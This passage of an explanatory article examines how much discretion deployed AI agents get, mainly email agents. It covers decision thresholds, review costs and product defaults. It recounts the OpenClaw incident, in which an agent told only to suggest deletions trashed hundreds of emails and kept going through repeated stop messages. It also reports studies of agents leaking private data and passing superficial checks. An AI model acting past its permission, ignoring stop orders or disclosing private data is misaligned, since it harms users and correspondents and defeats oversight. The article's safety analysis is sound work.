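# Bounded Discretion in Deployed AI Agents: Email Triage, Software Dependencies, Procurement and Clinical Prioritisation

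## What agents decide on their own and how limits are set

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools, such as a mail program, a code editor or a payment service, rather than only producing text. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a layer of control around one or more language models handles planning, memory, tool use and the decision when to stop. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal states a goal, and while pursuing it the agent makes choices that the principal never specified. These choices are called intermediate decisions, and a long task can contain hundreds of them.

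The request "clear my inbox" leaves an agent with many decisions, and few people who type it have all of them in mind. "Clear" could mean delete, archive or mark as read. The agent has to decide how far back to go and whether to identify junk by the sender, the subject line or the fact that nobody opened the message. It also has to decide whether to follow the unsubscribe links in many newsletters, which can tell a spammer that the address is live. An old thread may hold the only copy of a contract, and a message from an unknown address may be spam or come from a new client. If a message contains a question, the agent can answer it, leave it alone or draft an answer for later. The agent also has to decide what to do if the mail server returns an error halfway through, and whether to report at the end what it did with the messages.

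*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, divides what a request leaves open into four questions: what the principal is asking for, what evidence the agent may rely on, what method it may use, and on whose authority it acts. For an agent asked to clear an inbox, these become what "clear" means, whether a two-year-old contact list is good enough to tell clients from strangers, whether deleted mail must pass through a trash folder, and whether the agent may reply in the principal's name. Armesto and Kolb suspect that extra computing time spent on reasoning does little to fill these gaps, because somebody has to supply the missing answer or permission. They propose benchmarks to test this hypothesis.

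### Discretion and three ways to govern it

Discretion is the range of choices that instructions and limits leave to the agent. Lawyers have debated the discretion of judges, police officers and civil servants for decades. Their best-known image of it comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Model of Rules* (1967), which compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an open area that exists only because a belt of restriction surrounds it. On this view, a description of an agent's discretion has to start with its limits. An agent told to archive newsletters older than a month and touch nothing else has little discretion, though it still decides what counts as a newsletter.

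C. J. Davis (2022), in *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*, objects that this picture of discretion counts only rules as constraints, when social forces can direct a decision just as firmly. Similarly, limits on a software agent rule out some actions, but its choice among the rest depends on its training, its default settings and perhaps which option a search happened to return first.

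In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis asked how to reduce injustice in officials' use of discretionary power. He proposed abolishing the power they do not need and confining, structuring and checking the rest. The sociologist Albert Reiss (1970), reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, identified the main means of doing each of the last three: rules confine discretion, openness structures it, and supervision and review check it. For an inbox agent, a ban on permanent deletion confines discretion, a written sorting policy and a log that gives a reason for each action structure it, and a weekly review of the trash folder by someone who can restore messages checks it.

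Davis wanted limits on discretion set at "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances", not at the maximum. Reiss objected that Davis never explained how to find that optimum, and that adding rules can enlarge discretion, since the official then chooses which rule to apply. Both objections also apply to agents. For example, a prompt with forty exceptions leaves the model to decide which exception fits.

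The law professor Frank Remington, who reviewed the same book much more enthusiastically in 1969, applied it to the police of Madison, Wisconsin. The city council had closed the parks after 10 p.m., and when the police chief asked whether to enforce the ordinance literally, council members told him to use "common sense". In the spring of 1969 officers blocked off one street so students could dance in it. Some weeks later they tried to prevent a dance on another street, and a three-day riot followed. Nobody made clear afterwards who had decided to stop the second dance, or whether anyone had. Remington recommended narrower ordinances where the council could write them, stated criteria where it could not, public reasons for each policy, and review by the mayor and council.

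Remington argued that legislatures often write broad laws on purpose, for example by wording gambling statutes widely so that commercial gamblers find no loophole, while expecting the police to leave social card games alone. On this point Remington disagreed with Davis, who wanted to move the criminal law as far as possible towards fixed rules. Principals also give agents broad instructions deliberately. "Clear my inbox" is short because spelling out every case could take longer than clearing the inbox by hand, so requiring complete instructions would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

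### Ability, permission and confidence

An agent's ability, permission and confidence are distinct, though people often confuse them. Ability depends on skill and access, permission comes from the principal, and confidence is the probability the agent assigns to being right. An agent can have any one of these without the others. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it. Similarly, a mail agent whose login includes the delete function can erase every message, even if the principal supplied the login only for labelling. Being 99% sure that a thread is finished does not give the agent permission to delete it.

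When a principal grants authority in ordinary language, the agent can only estimate whether the grant covers a given action, so its confidence matters. Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that a principal authorises in advance. In one version, the agent may act alone only if the probability that the action meets every condition reaches a threshold, which never falls as the action becomes more severe. For example, the threshold might be 80% for filing a newsletter and 99.9% for sending a contract.

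The threshold depends on the probability the agent reports, which may not be reliable. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a distinction from research on metacognition between expressing confidence and being able to tell one's correct judgements from one's mistaken ones. If an agent reports 99% for every message, the threshold can't separate the messages it has judged correctly from those it hasn't.

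This is a good reason to enforce some limits outside the model. An authority limit is any stated bound on what the agent may do, such as a spending cap or a ban on deletion. A limit that the principal writes only into the prompt is an instruction, and it holds only as long as the model follows it. The model can misread it, lose track of it in a long session, or obey a contrary instruction that a stranger has planted in an incoming email. Armesto and Kolb write that "prompts are not durable contracts". An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies. For example, a mail server can reject any delete command from the agent's login, whatever the model has concluded.

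The main example is an employee's agent that has to rebook a business trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent may proceed alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It may hold a fare and draft a notice to the traveller. It must escalate the decision to a person if the trip is international, there is a visa risk or the fare difference is larger. If the booking tool enforces the $200 limit, the agent cannot hold a fare that costs $240 more, which it could still do if the limit were only in the prompt and it reasoned its way to accepting the increase.

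Enforced limits have their own drawbacks. Software can compare two numbers or recognise a command, but it has no simple test for "important", so "delete nothing important" has to remain an instruction. The nearest enforced limits are cruder: they either ban deletion or allow it only into a folder that keeps messages for thirty days. Limits on single steps also miss combinations. Armesto and Kolb describe an institution that lets the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both in one workflow. Similarly, ten purchases of $150 would each pass a $200 per-purchase cap but total $1,500. Some limits therefore have to apply to the whole sequence or to a running total.

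### Six questions about any decision

How tight a limit should be depends on the decision. Six questions bring out most of what matters:

1. How large can the loss be? The worst plausible case counts as well as the usual one. A misfiled newsletter typically costs a minute of searching, a lost contract possibly a client.
2. Can anyone undo it? A principal can reverse archiving with a click. A sent message stays sent.
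3. Who bears the loss? The principal has at least chosen to use an agent. The job applicant whose letter lands in the junk folder has not.
4. How soon would somebody notice? A trash folder that empties after thirty days protects only against mistakes that come to light within thirty days. A rude reply may bring a complaint within the hour, whereas a message that the agent has hidden produces no signal at all.
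5. How often does the decision repeat? Repetition multiplies small losses. It also lets the principal measure the error rate, which a one-off decision does not.
6. Does someone gain by manipulating it? Anyone can send an email, and a sender who learns what the agent treats as urgent can write accordingly. An error rate measured on ordinary mail is a poor guide to mail that somebody wrote to deceive.

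An agent may need very different limits for actions that look alike to the software. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a personal assistant with access to its user's email and calendar, which may reschedule a routine appointment but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting. Both actions use the same tool and calendar, but they differ in how much is lost, how many other people are affected, and whether those people will still be free if the user tries to restore the meeting.

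### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent in doubt can also ask the user, and researchers have modelled the choice between acting and asking mathematically since at least 1999. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an assistant that Microsoft researchers added to the Outlook mail program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the result, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

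An agent should choose the option with the highest expected value. Acting is better than doing nothing when qB > (1 − q)H, where q is the probability that the user wants the action, B is the user's gain from a wanted action, and H is the harm from an unwanted one. The agent should therefore act when q is greater than H/(B + H). This threshold is 50% when harm and benefit are equal, and 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit.

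Asking adds a third option. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, and less useful than a wanted action done without fuss. Horvitz scored each outcome between 0 and 1. These scores are invented for illustration:

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Let q be the probability that the user wants the action. Asking gains 0.5 over doing nothing if the user wants the action and loses 0.2 if not, so asking is better than doing nothing once q passes 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Acting gains 0.1 over asking if the user wants the action and loses 0.8 if not, so acting is better than asking once q passes 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Between the two thresholds, the agent should ask.

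The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz noted that an interruption is more harmful when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers it. If an unwanted action becomes easy to reverse and its score in the table rises from 0 to 0.7, the threshold for acting drops from 89% to 50%. A trash folder, which makes deletions reversible, can therefore justify giving an agent much more freedom even if its judgement has not improved.

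Horvitz also recommended doing less, but doing it correctly, when the evidence is weak. If LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. A mail agent can likewise move doubtful messages to a separate folder.

LookOut's typical mistake was to open an unwanted window or make a wrong entry that the user had not yet saved. An agent that sends, deletes and pays has a much larger H, which is also harder to estimate. The people it asks may also be slow to answer. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that escalation achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

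### When a review pays for itself

Human review is a person's check of a proposed or completed action, with the power to stop or reverse it. Horvitz's paper contains no formula for it, but the same kind of reasoning gives one. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, r the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches in time, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of the review. Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review, the principal pays c every time and still suffers the mistakes that slip through, at an average of p × (1 − r) × L. Review is the cheaper course when

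p × r × L > c

Suppose an agent mislabels one newsletter in a hundred, each mistake costs the reader $20 because they miss a renewal offer, and each check takes 50 cents of someone's time. The expected loss per newsletter, p × L, is then 20 cents. Checking 1,000 newsletters would cost the principal $500 and prevent at most $200 in losses.

If a mistake costs $5,000 and p stays at 1%, the expected loss is $50 per action, and a 50-cent check is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 1% of mistakes. A decision of that size probably deserves a longer check. If the longer check costs $20, the reviewer has to catch more than 40% of mistakes, which is not trivial. Researchers have measured r, the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, for people who approve the actions of coding agents. A principal who assumes that r is close to 1 may be paying for checks that catch few mistakes. The share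 may also fall as the number of reviews grows, in which case checking every newsletter would lead reviewers to miss more of the $5,000 mistakes.

The formula leaves out a good deal. Reviewers sometimes stop actions that were right, and c should include these false alarms. L normally covers only the principal's own loss, so it omits the harm to the applicant whose email went to the junk folder unless somebody adds it, and the principal has little reason to. The formula also cannot account for rights. A patient may be entitled to a person's judgement even where the formula favours leaving the decision to the agent, and some laws require human oversight of certain decisions for reasons other than cost.

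An agent's mistakes can come in clusters, which an average error rate does not show. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 messages can mean a hundred scattered mistakes, or one misreading that sends a hundred messages from the same client to the trash in an afternoon. The second case can lose the client. Copies of one model may make the same misreading in thousands of inboxes at once. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a message will also tend to miss whatever the summary gets wrong. An enforced cap on how many messages the agent may move in an hour can limit the damage from such mistakes more than a reviewer who checks messages one by one.

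## Sorting mail: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, an agent moved hundreds of messages out of the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, in Yue's case a Mac mini, and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Krebs on Security (2026) dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025 and describes it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life.

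Yue had used the agent successfully for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox" before she tried it on her real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some other accounts at her request. In posts on X, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue said she had asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". So the agent had permission to move mail in some accounts but only to make suggestions in this one.

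Yue's screenshot shows the agent's commands and her replies. One command had the comment "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

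Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) says more than 200 and Windows Central says "hundreds", while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Çıtak also writes that the agent recognised its error and stopped by itself, which contradicts Yue's account.

The stop messages failed at least partly because of their wording. Another user told Yue on X that OpenClaw aborted a run when it received the single word "stop", but PC Gamer noticed that she never sent the word on its own. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added more stop phrases. According to the OpenClaw release notes, "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" now halt the agent too. Two of Yue's three orders would therefore have worked a few days later, but the notes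 do not list the third, "Stop don't do anything".

### How a session can lose an instruction

Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction works as follows:

1. A language model has no memory of a session beyond the text it receives at each step. Before every action, OpenClaw sends it the conversation so far, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of its commands. In Yue's case, that output included data from her mail.
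2. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. When a session nears the limit, OpenClaw has a model summarise the older messages. Documentation that OpenClaw published in early 2026 describes this as automatic by default.
4. The summary takes the place of the older messages, and the most recent ones stay word for word.
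5. The model continues from the summary and the recent messages. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

A hypothetical summary might read "User wants old mail cleared; keep list made; 400 messages left to check". This describes the work accurately but omits the rule. Rules are easy to lose this way because the summary is meant to help the agent continue the task, and an instruction from the start of the session seems less useful for that than the list of messages still to process.

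No one has independently confirmed that this happened to Yue. She wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files, but might have missed one and had not yet figured this part out. A leftover instruction could have contributed. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that neither session logs nor a review by the developers is public. The evidence may still exist. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that the software stores session data on the user's computer and renames a transcript rather than erasing it when the user deletes the session. The transcript also contains the compaction summary, so reading the summary would show whether the rule survived.

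Experiments make the explanation plausible. For *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled one experiment on the incident. They asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told to. They let the session grow past 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30. The instruction to wait survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%).

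The agent in that experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, but newer models also have this problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

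In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) compared how compaction affected compliance with different kinds of rule across seven models. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of prohibitions that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by 6 points. Yue's instruction was more like a company rule, since models aren't trained to treat archiving an old newsletter as wrong.

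Chen found no such rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that compaction leaves intact. Repeating the rule helps less, as the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions when Wang and colleagues restated it immediately after compaction.

OpenClaw's developers now give users' messages more protection. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction*, describes a summariser that reserves a quarter of its input for the user's older messages when a history is too long to fit. The software also keeps a copy of the active request through repeated compactions. According to the same page, older details and pending requests may still drop out.

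### Why the small inbox was a poor test

Yue wrote that she "got overconfident" after weeks of success. Those weeks were good evidence about the agent's suggestions on a small inbox, but probably gave no evidence about compaction, which happens only when a session fills the context window. Suppose an email takes 500 tokens and compaction starts at 100,000. A test inbox of 50 messages uses 25,000 tokens, so repeating the test would never trigger compaction, the step that fails. An inbox of 5,000 messages would trigger it after about 200 of them.

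Even when compaction does occur, session length affects how many of the user's rules survive it. In one set of agent sessions, Wang and colleagues found that some summaries kept about 90% of users' rules at 10,000 tokens, but fewer as the sessions grew. A better test would use a full-sized copy of the real inbox, or force an early compaction with OpenClaw's /compact command and then check whether the agent still waits for approval.

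The real inbox differed from the test inbox in stakes as well as size. A mistake in a test inbox does no harm, so the test could not show how bad a mistake in the real one would be or how long Yue would need to stop it.

### Three decisions in one cleanup

Once the agent began to act, it had to settle what counted as unimportant, whether to archive a message or trash it, and how many messages to handle before reporting back. Here are the answers to the six questions that determine how tight a limit should be:

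| | What is unimportant | Archive or trash | One message or hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible loss | The only copy of a contract | Archive: some searching. Trash: the message | Most of an inbox |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if they know what is missing | Archive: at any time. Trash: for 30 days | Yes, with a long sorting job |
| Who bears the loss? | Yue, and people awaiting replies | Mostly Yue | Yue and many correspondents |
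| How soon would somebody notice? | Perhaps never | At the next search | Within minutes if she is watching |
| How often does it repeat? | With every message | With every message | Once per batch |
| Who could manipulate it? | Any sender | Any sender, by planting an instruction | Any sender, by planting an instruction |

Yue wanted help with the first decision, and a bad suggestion would have wasted only a few seconds of her reading time. The second decision needed little judgement, because an agent in doubt should archive. Archiving clears an inbox as well as trashing does, and it sets no deadline for finding mistakes. The number of messages was the main reason errors of judgement became an emergency, and it is also the easiest factor for software to limit.

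### What Yue could recover

Most of the mail was probably recoverable, judging by the screenshot. The agent used gog, a command-line tool for Google accounts, and mentioned trashing messages in its comment. Gog's documentation lists separate commands for moving a message to the trash and deleting it permanently, and permanent deletion needs a broader permission from Google. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days, according to the documentation of gmcli, a similar tool. Archived messages stay in the account indefinitely.

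Yue could therefore have restored trashed messages from Gmail's trash folder and found archived ones by searching all her mail. The press reports do not say whether she did, or whether anything was lost for good. Separating the agent's deletions from her own would have been harder, since both end up in the same folder. OpenClaw's transcript, which records the agent's commands, could help with that.

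### What a limit would have changed

The number of messages affected is the agent's speed multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. At an assumed 50 messages per minute, an agent that runs for five minutes moves 250. If Yue had been away for an hour, it would have moved 3,000, or all of them if the inbox held fewer. A faster way to stop the agent reduces that number only if somebody is watching.

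A cap on actions limits what the agent can do however long the user is away. With a cap of 20 messages per run, the agent moves no more than 20 whether Yue returns after five minutes or an hour. The cap has to count everything the agent does until a person approves more. The screenshot shows a search limited to 20 results, but the agent could search again. The agent also must not be able to change the cap. cull-gmail, another mail tool, processes one page of 200 messages by default, but a user can remove the limit by setting the number of pages to zero, and so can an agent that writes its own commands. Even if the default had stayed in place, it would have allowed four-fifths of the 250 messages through.

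Caps are a nuisance when the principal wants 3,000 newsletters gone, since approving them 20 at a time takes 150 approvals. It is better to let the principal approve a list, such as the one Yue had asked for, and have the software move exactly the messages on it.

Removing the agent's permission to delete mail would have helped only if it also lost permission to move mail to the trash. Gmcli requests a Google permission that allows archiving and trashing but not permanent deletion, so all 250 messages could still have left the inbox. ClawHub's *gog restricted*, a cut-down version of gog, also blocks the trash command, so no messages would have been trashed. Yue could have gone further and given the agent read-only access to this inbox, because an agent only needs to read mail to suggest deletions. Gog now has a read-only mode, though it may not have had one in February. The other accounts,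 where the agent was supposed to archive mail, would have needed a separate setting.

A delay before permanent deletion leaves the 250 messages in the trash but makes the mistake much easier to reverse. At ten seconds per message, Yue can check them all in about 42 minutes, and she loses nothing permanently if she starts within 30 days. The delay is reliable only if the agent cannot empty the trash, so it works best with a permission like gmcli's. It doesn't help a client whose urgent message sits in the trash for a week.

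### Was it the user's mistake?

Many people replied that Yue had only herself to blame, and she called it a "rookie mistake". Commenters cited by Tom's Hardware said that a rule given only in the chat was almost bound to disappear eventually, and that she should have known the stop command. The criticism is fair about access, because Yue gave an agent the power to remove mail when she wanted only suggestions, and she relied on one sentence to restrain it.

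It is less convincing about the lost instruction. In early 2026 OpenClaw showed a notice of compaction in the chat only in verbose mode, so a user with ordinary settings could easily miss that a rule had disappeared. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, notes that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website offered to clear the user's inbox. Most people who accept that offer will know less about language models than a director of alignment does. Ahmed also reports the reaction of Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. Companies can also avoid accountability by blaming the user.

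It also matters that the developers can prevent the next case more easily than users can. Each user would have to learn about compaction and the exact stop word separately, whereas the developers extended the list of stop phrases for everyone in one release. When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it apologised and saved a rule to its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. That file survives compaction, but the mail tool does not check it before carrying out a command.

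## Ranking, hiding and answering mail

An email agent can do harm without deleting anything, because it chooses which messages its user sees first, which ones it summarises or files away, and in some products what to answer. Hundreds of missing messages alert a user that something has gone wrong, but a client's complaint ranked forty-first in the inbox does not. Nobody can take back a reply once the recipient has read it.

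### What current products do by default

AI Inbox, a Gmail feature still in beta, picks to-dos and topics out of recent mail and shows them in a separate view. Mehta (2026) reports in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that it began reaching Workspace accounts, the kind companies use, in October 2026, though only in English and in the US. It selects items automatically, but the user must click to reply or mark a to-do as done. According to Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, the view covers only Gmail's Primary tab and does not support attachments, so a deadline given only in an attached PDF will probably not become a to-do.

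Copilot in Outlook waits for a command such as "Archive all unread emails from Sarah today" and asks for confirmation only if the command affects more than five emails. It can also set up standing rules that sort future mail, but the user must confirm each rule before it takes effect.

Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft product, is an agent that writes and sends email. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes an approval dialog that appears before a message goes out, and tells users to check the recipients and content there.

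| Step | What starts it | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Inbox selects to-dos and topics | Runs alone | Yes, by hiding the view |
| AI Inbox marks all its emails as read | One click | Only if the user remembers which were unread |
| Copilot archives, deletes or moves up to five emails | A command | Usually, by moving them back |
| Copilot does the same to six or more | A command and a confirmation | Usually, with more work |
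| Copilot creates a sorting rule | A command and a confirmation | Yes, but mail it has already moved stays moved |
| Cowork sends an email | A request and an approval | No |

Users can relax the requirement that they approve each email before Copilot Cowork sends it. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes a "Don't ask again" option, which sends the message and skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation, so the user doesn't see a preview of the later emails. For a recurring task, Cowork may collect the approvals during setup so that the task can later run unattended.

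Google seems to be preparing a similar agent. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes text found in the Gmail app about assigning to-dos to Gemini, Google's AI model, which would wait for confirmation before sending anything.

### Ranking by the cost of delay

Two older systems with published designs show how a program can decide which messages matter. Microsoft researchers built one of them, Priorities, for Outlook 2000. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; the online copy of a 1999 conference paper) defines a message's urgency as the expected loss from reading it late. Horvitz had already applied the same measure to patients waiting for emergency care.

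Priorities sorted messages into classes of urgency, each with its own loss per hour of delay. It could not be sure of the class, so it weighted each loss by a probability:

expected loss per hour = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the message belongs to a class, and c is the loss per hour of delay for that class. Suppose urgent mail costs the user $20 per hour of delay and ordinary mail costs nothing. A message with a 30% chance of being urgent then has an expected loss of $6 per hour, and one with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $1 per hour. Priorities could list the first message above the second.

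The agent can use the same number to decide whether to interrupt the user. If the user will next check mail in two hours, waiting costs an expected $12 for the first message and $2 for the second. An interruption that costs $5 is worthwhile only for the first message. Delaying four messages like the second would cost an expected $8, so one alert about all four could be worthwhile even if it cost a little more than $5.

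The probabilities came from a text classifier trained on about 1,500 messages, half of them high priority. It used clues such as the sender's place in the organisation, whether the message went to one person or a mailing list, and phrases like "as soon as possible". One of the researchers rated 200 of their own emails from 1 to 100, and these ratings correlated at 0.9 with the system's scores. That is a strong result, but it comes from one person's mail over three days, and a few scores could still be badly wrong despite the high correlation.

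A constant loss per hour also describes deadlines poorly. If a bid is due on Friday, the user may lose nothing by reading the message about it on Thursday, but the whole contract by reading it on Saturday. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that real losses need not grow evenly, and used constant rates as a simplification.

### Ranking by what the user will probably do

*Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010) introduced Gmail's Priority Inbox as an experimental feature. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) explains that it ranked mail by the probability that the user would act on it, for example by opening it or replying, within a period of days. This is easier to measure than the loss from reading a message late, which Priorities estimated. The two can rank mail differently, since a user is more likely to open a joke from a friend than a letter from the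 tax office, but loses more by reading the letter late.

The system used several hundred features, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads and whether the recipient started the thread. Each feature had a weight common to all users and a correction for each user. The weighted sum gave a probability, and a message counted as important if that probability passed a threshold that also varied by user.

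Its classifications matched what users later did about 80% of the time. The share of important messages it missed was three to four times the share of unimportant messages it promoted. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that this overstates the misses, because people open plenty of mail they know to be unimportant, and each such message counted as a miss. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the error rate was 45% with the common weights alone, 38% with personal weights and 31% with personal thresholds as well. These rates overstate the error across all mail, because users mostly mark messages by hand when the label is wrong.

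Priority Inbox had a modest benefit. About 2,000 Google employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues with similar volumes, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. They were also more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, which makes it more harmful when the system ranks an important message low.

Measured accuracy was two or three points higher among active users of the feature than in the control group. Aberdeen and colleagues attribute this to the display, because people open what they see first and the system then counts those messages as important. A ranking can therefore seem more accurate by changing what its user reads.

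### Why a hidden message stays hidden

Suppose a far better filter hides only 1 in 500 important messages. Its user receives 10 important and 30 unimportant messages each working day, or 2,500 and 7,500 a year. The filter hides five important messages a year, along with all the unimportant ones.

Perhaps four of the five senders write again or call, and the user apologises and may blame a busy week. The fifth, a job applicant or possible client, takes the silence for a refusal and goes elsewhere. With no missed deadline or complaint to trace back to the filter, the user would probably describe it as flawless.

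A spot check is unlikely to correct that impression. Of the 7,505 hidden messages, about one in 1,500 is important, so a user who checks 100 at random has a less than 7% chance of finding a mistake. Checking them all at five seconds each takes more than ten hours a year. If the user's time is worth $36 an hour, each check costs five cents. If the user also recognises 80% of the important messages at a glance, checking them all pays for itself only when missing an important message costs more than about $94 on average. That may be worthwhile for a law firm, but rarely for a private account.

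The mistakes probably affect mostly strangers. A filter that relies on past contact has no data on a first-time sender, so it is more likely to hide a new client's email or rank it too low than to do so with one from a colleague who writes daily. The sender bears much of the loss and has no way to correct the filter.

Users also correct one kind of error more than the other. They mark an unimportant message at the top of the list because it annoys them, but leave an important message at the bottom unmarked because they haven't seen it. Priority Inbox adjusted a user's threshold when the user's corrections were consistently in one direction, so this imbalance could lead it to hide more mail.

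Explanations of a ranking are of limited help in finding messages wrongly ranked low. Prioritize, a Copilot feature in Outlook, gave each new email a high, normal or low priority. According to Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox*, selecting a message brought up a few lines on why Copilot considered it important. The user could see why a message had been ranked high, but had little reason to open one that had not. Prioritize also replaced the first line of each email in the list with a summary. If a summary omits "unless we hear from you by Friday", a reader may mistake a request for a notice and never open it.

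Microsoft is now withdrawing Prioritize. According to Endicott's *Outlook is about to lose this Copilot-powered inbox feature* (2026), the withdrawal runs from 26 October 2026 to March 2027, while Infobae's *Usuarios de Outlook perderán la opción de Copilot que organizaba correos automáticamente* (2026) predicted that the feature would be gone by mid-November. Microsoft called the change a cleanup and reported no fault in the ranking.

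### How well agents handle mail

Mistakes are easier to observe when agents act on mail. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks in a simulated account with 65 messages, a calendar and contacts. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands ran without a technical error. It completed eight of nine folder tasks but only two of twelve that involved changing a calendar.

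In one unsuccessful run, an agent had to file unread mail into three folders in a set order. It sorted some messages, went back to listing mail, created the same three folders again and ran out of steps. The run still passed all six automatic checks, because they tested things like whether a folder existed. A user who glanced at the new folders might also have thought the job was done.

The low pass rates are partly due to flaws in the benchmark. Some tasks needed tools that the agents didn't have, and the simulated mailbox did not show an agent the effects of its changes. The models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026. The gap between commands that run and tasks that succeed is more informative than the pass rates, because an agent's log can show no errors even when the task failed.

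### Disclosure to the wrong person

A reply can reveal private information even if it is accurate and goes to the right person. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen: the agent includes more detail than the task needs, it posts something where too many people can read it, such as a group thread, or it leaves out the secret but gives enough context for the recipient to work it out. A message that declines a meeting "because of the clinic appointment on the oncology ward" is an example of the third.

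Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks in which only some of the available information was suitable for the recipient. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office items on a shopping list that also includes personal items. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%.

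These figures don't show how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych used a search procedure that kept tasks on which other models had leaked. The tasks also involved chat, calendars and shopping lists, not email. But all the agents faced the same tasks, so they can be compared with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of including the information the recipient needed, at 96.6% of tasks, against 81.2% for Opus 4.7. It also leaked the most, so a company that chose its email agent by task completion alone would have picked the worst agent for privacy. Three simple safeguards each reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where agents attempted the task, and the agents also completed more tasks.

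*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case in which someone other than an agent's owner asked it for the social security number in an email, and the agent refused. When asked to forward the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the social security number, bank account and medical details. The agent evidently recognised a sensitive item when the request named it, but not when it was part of a larger text. A limit on who may receive forwarded mail would have prevented the disclosure without requiring the agent to judge the contents.

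### Promises made in a reply

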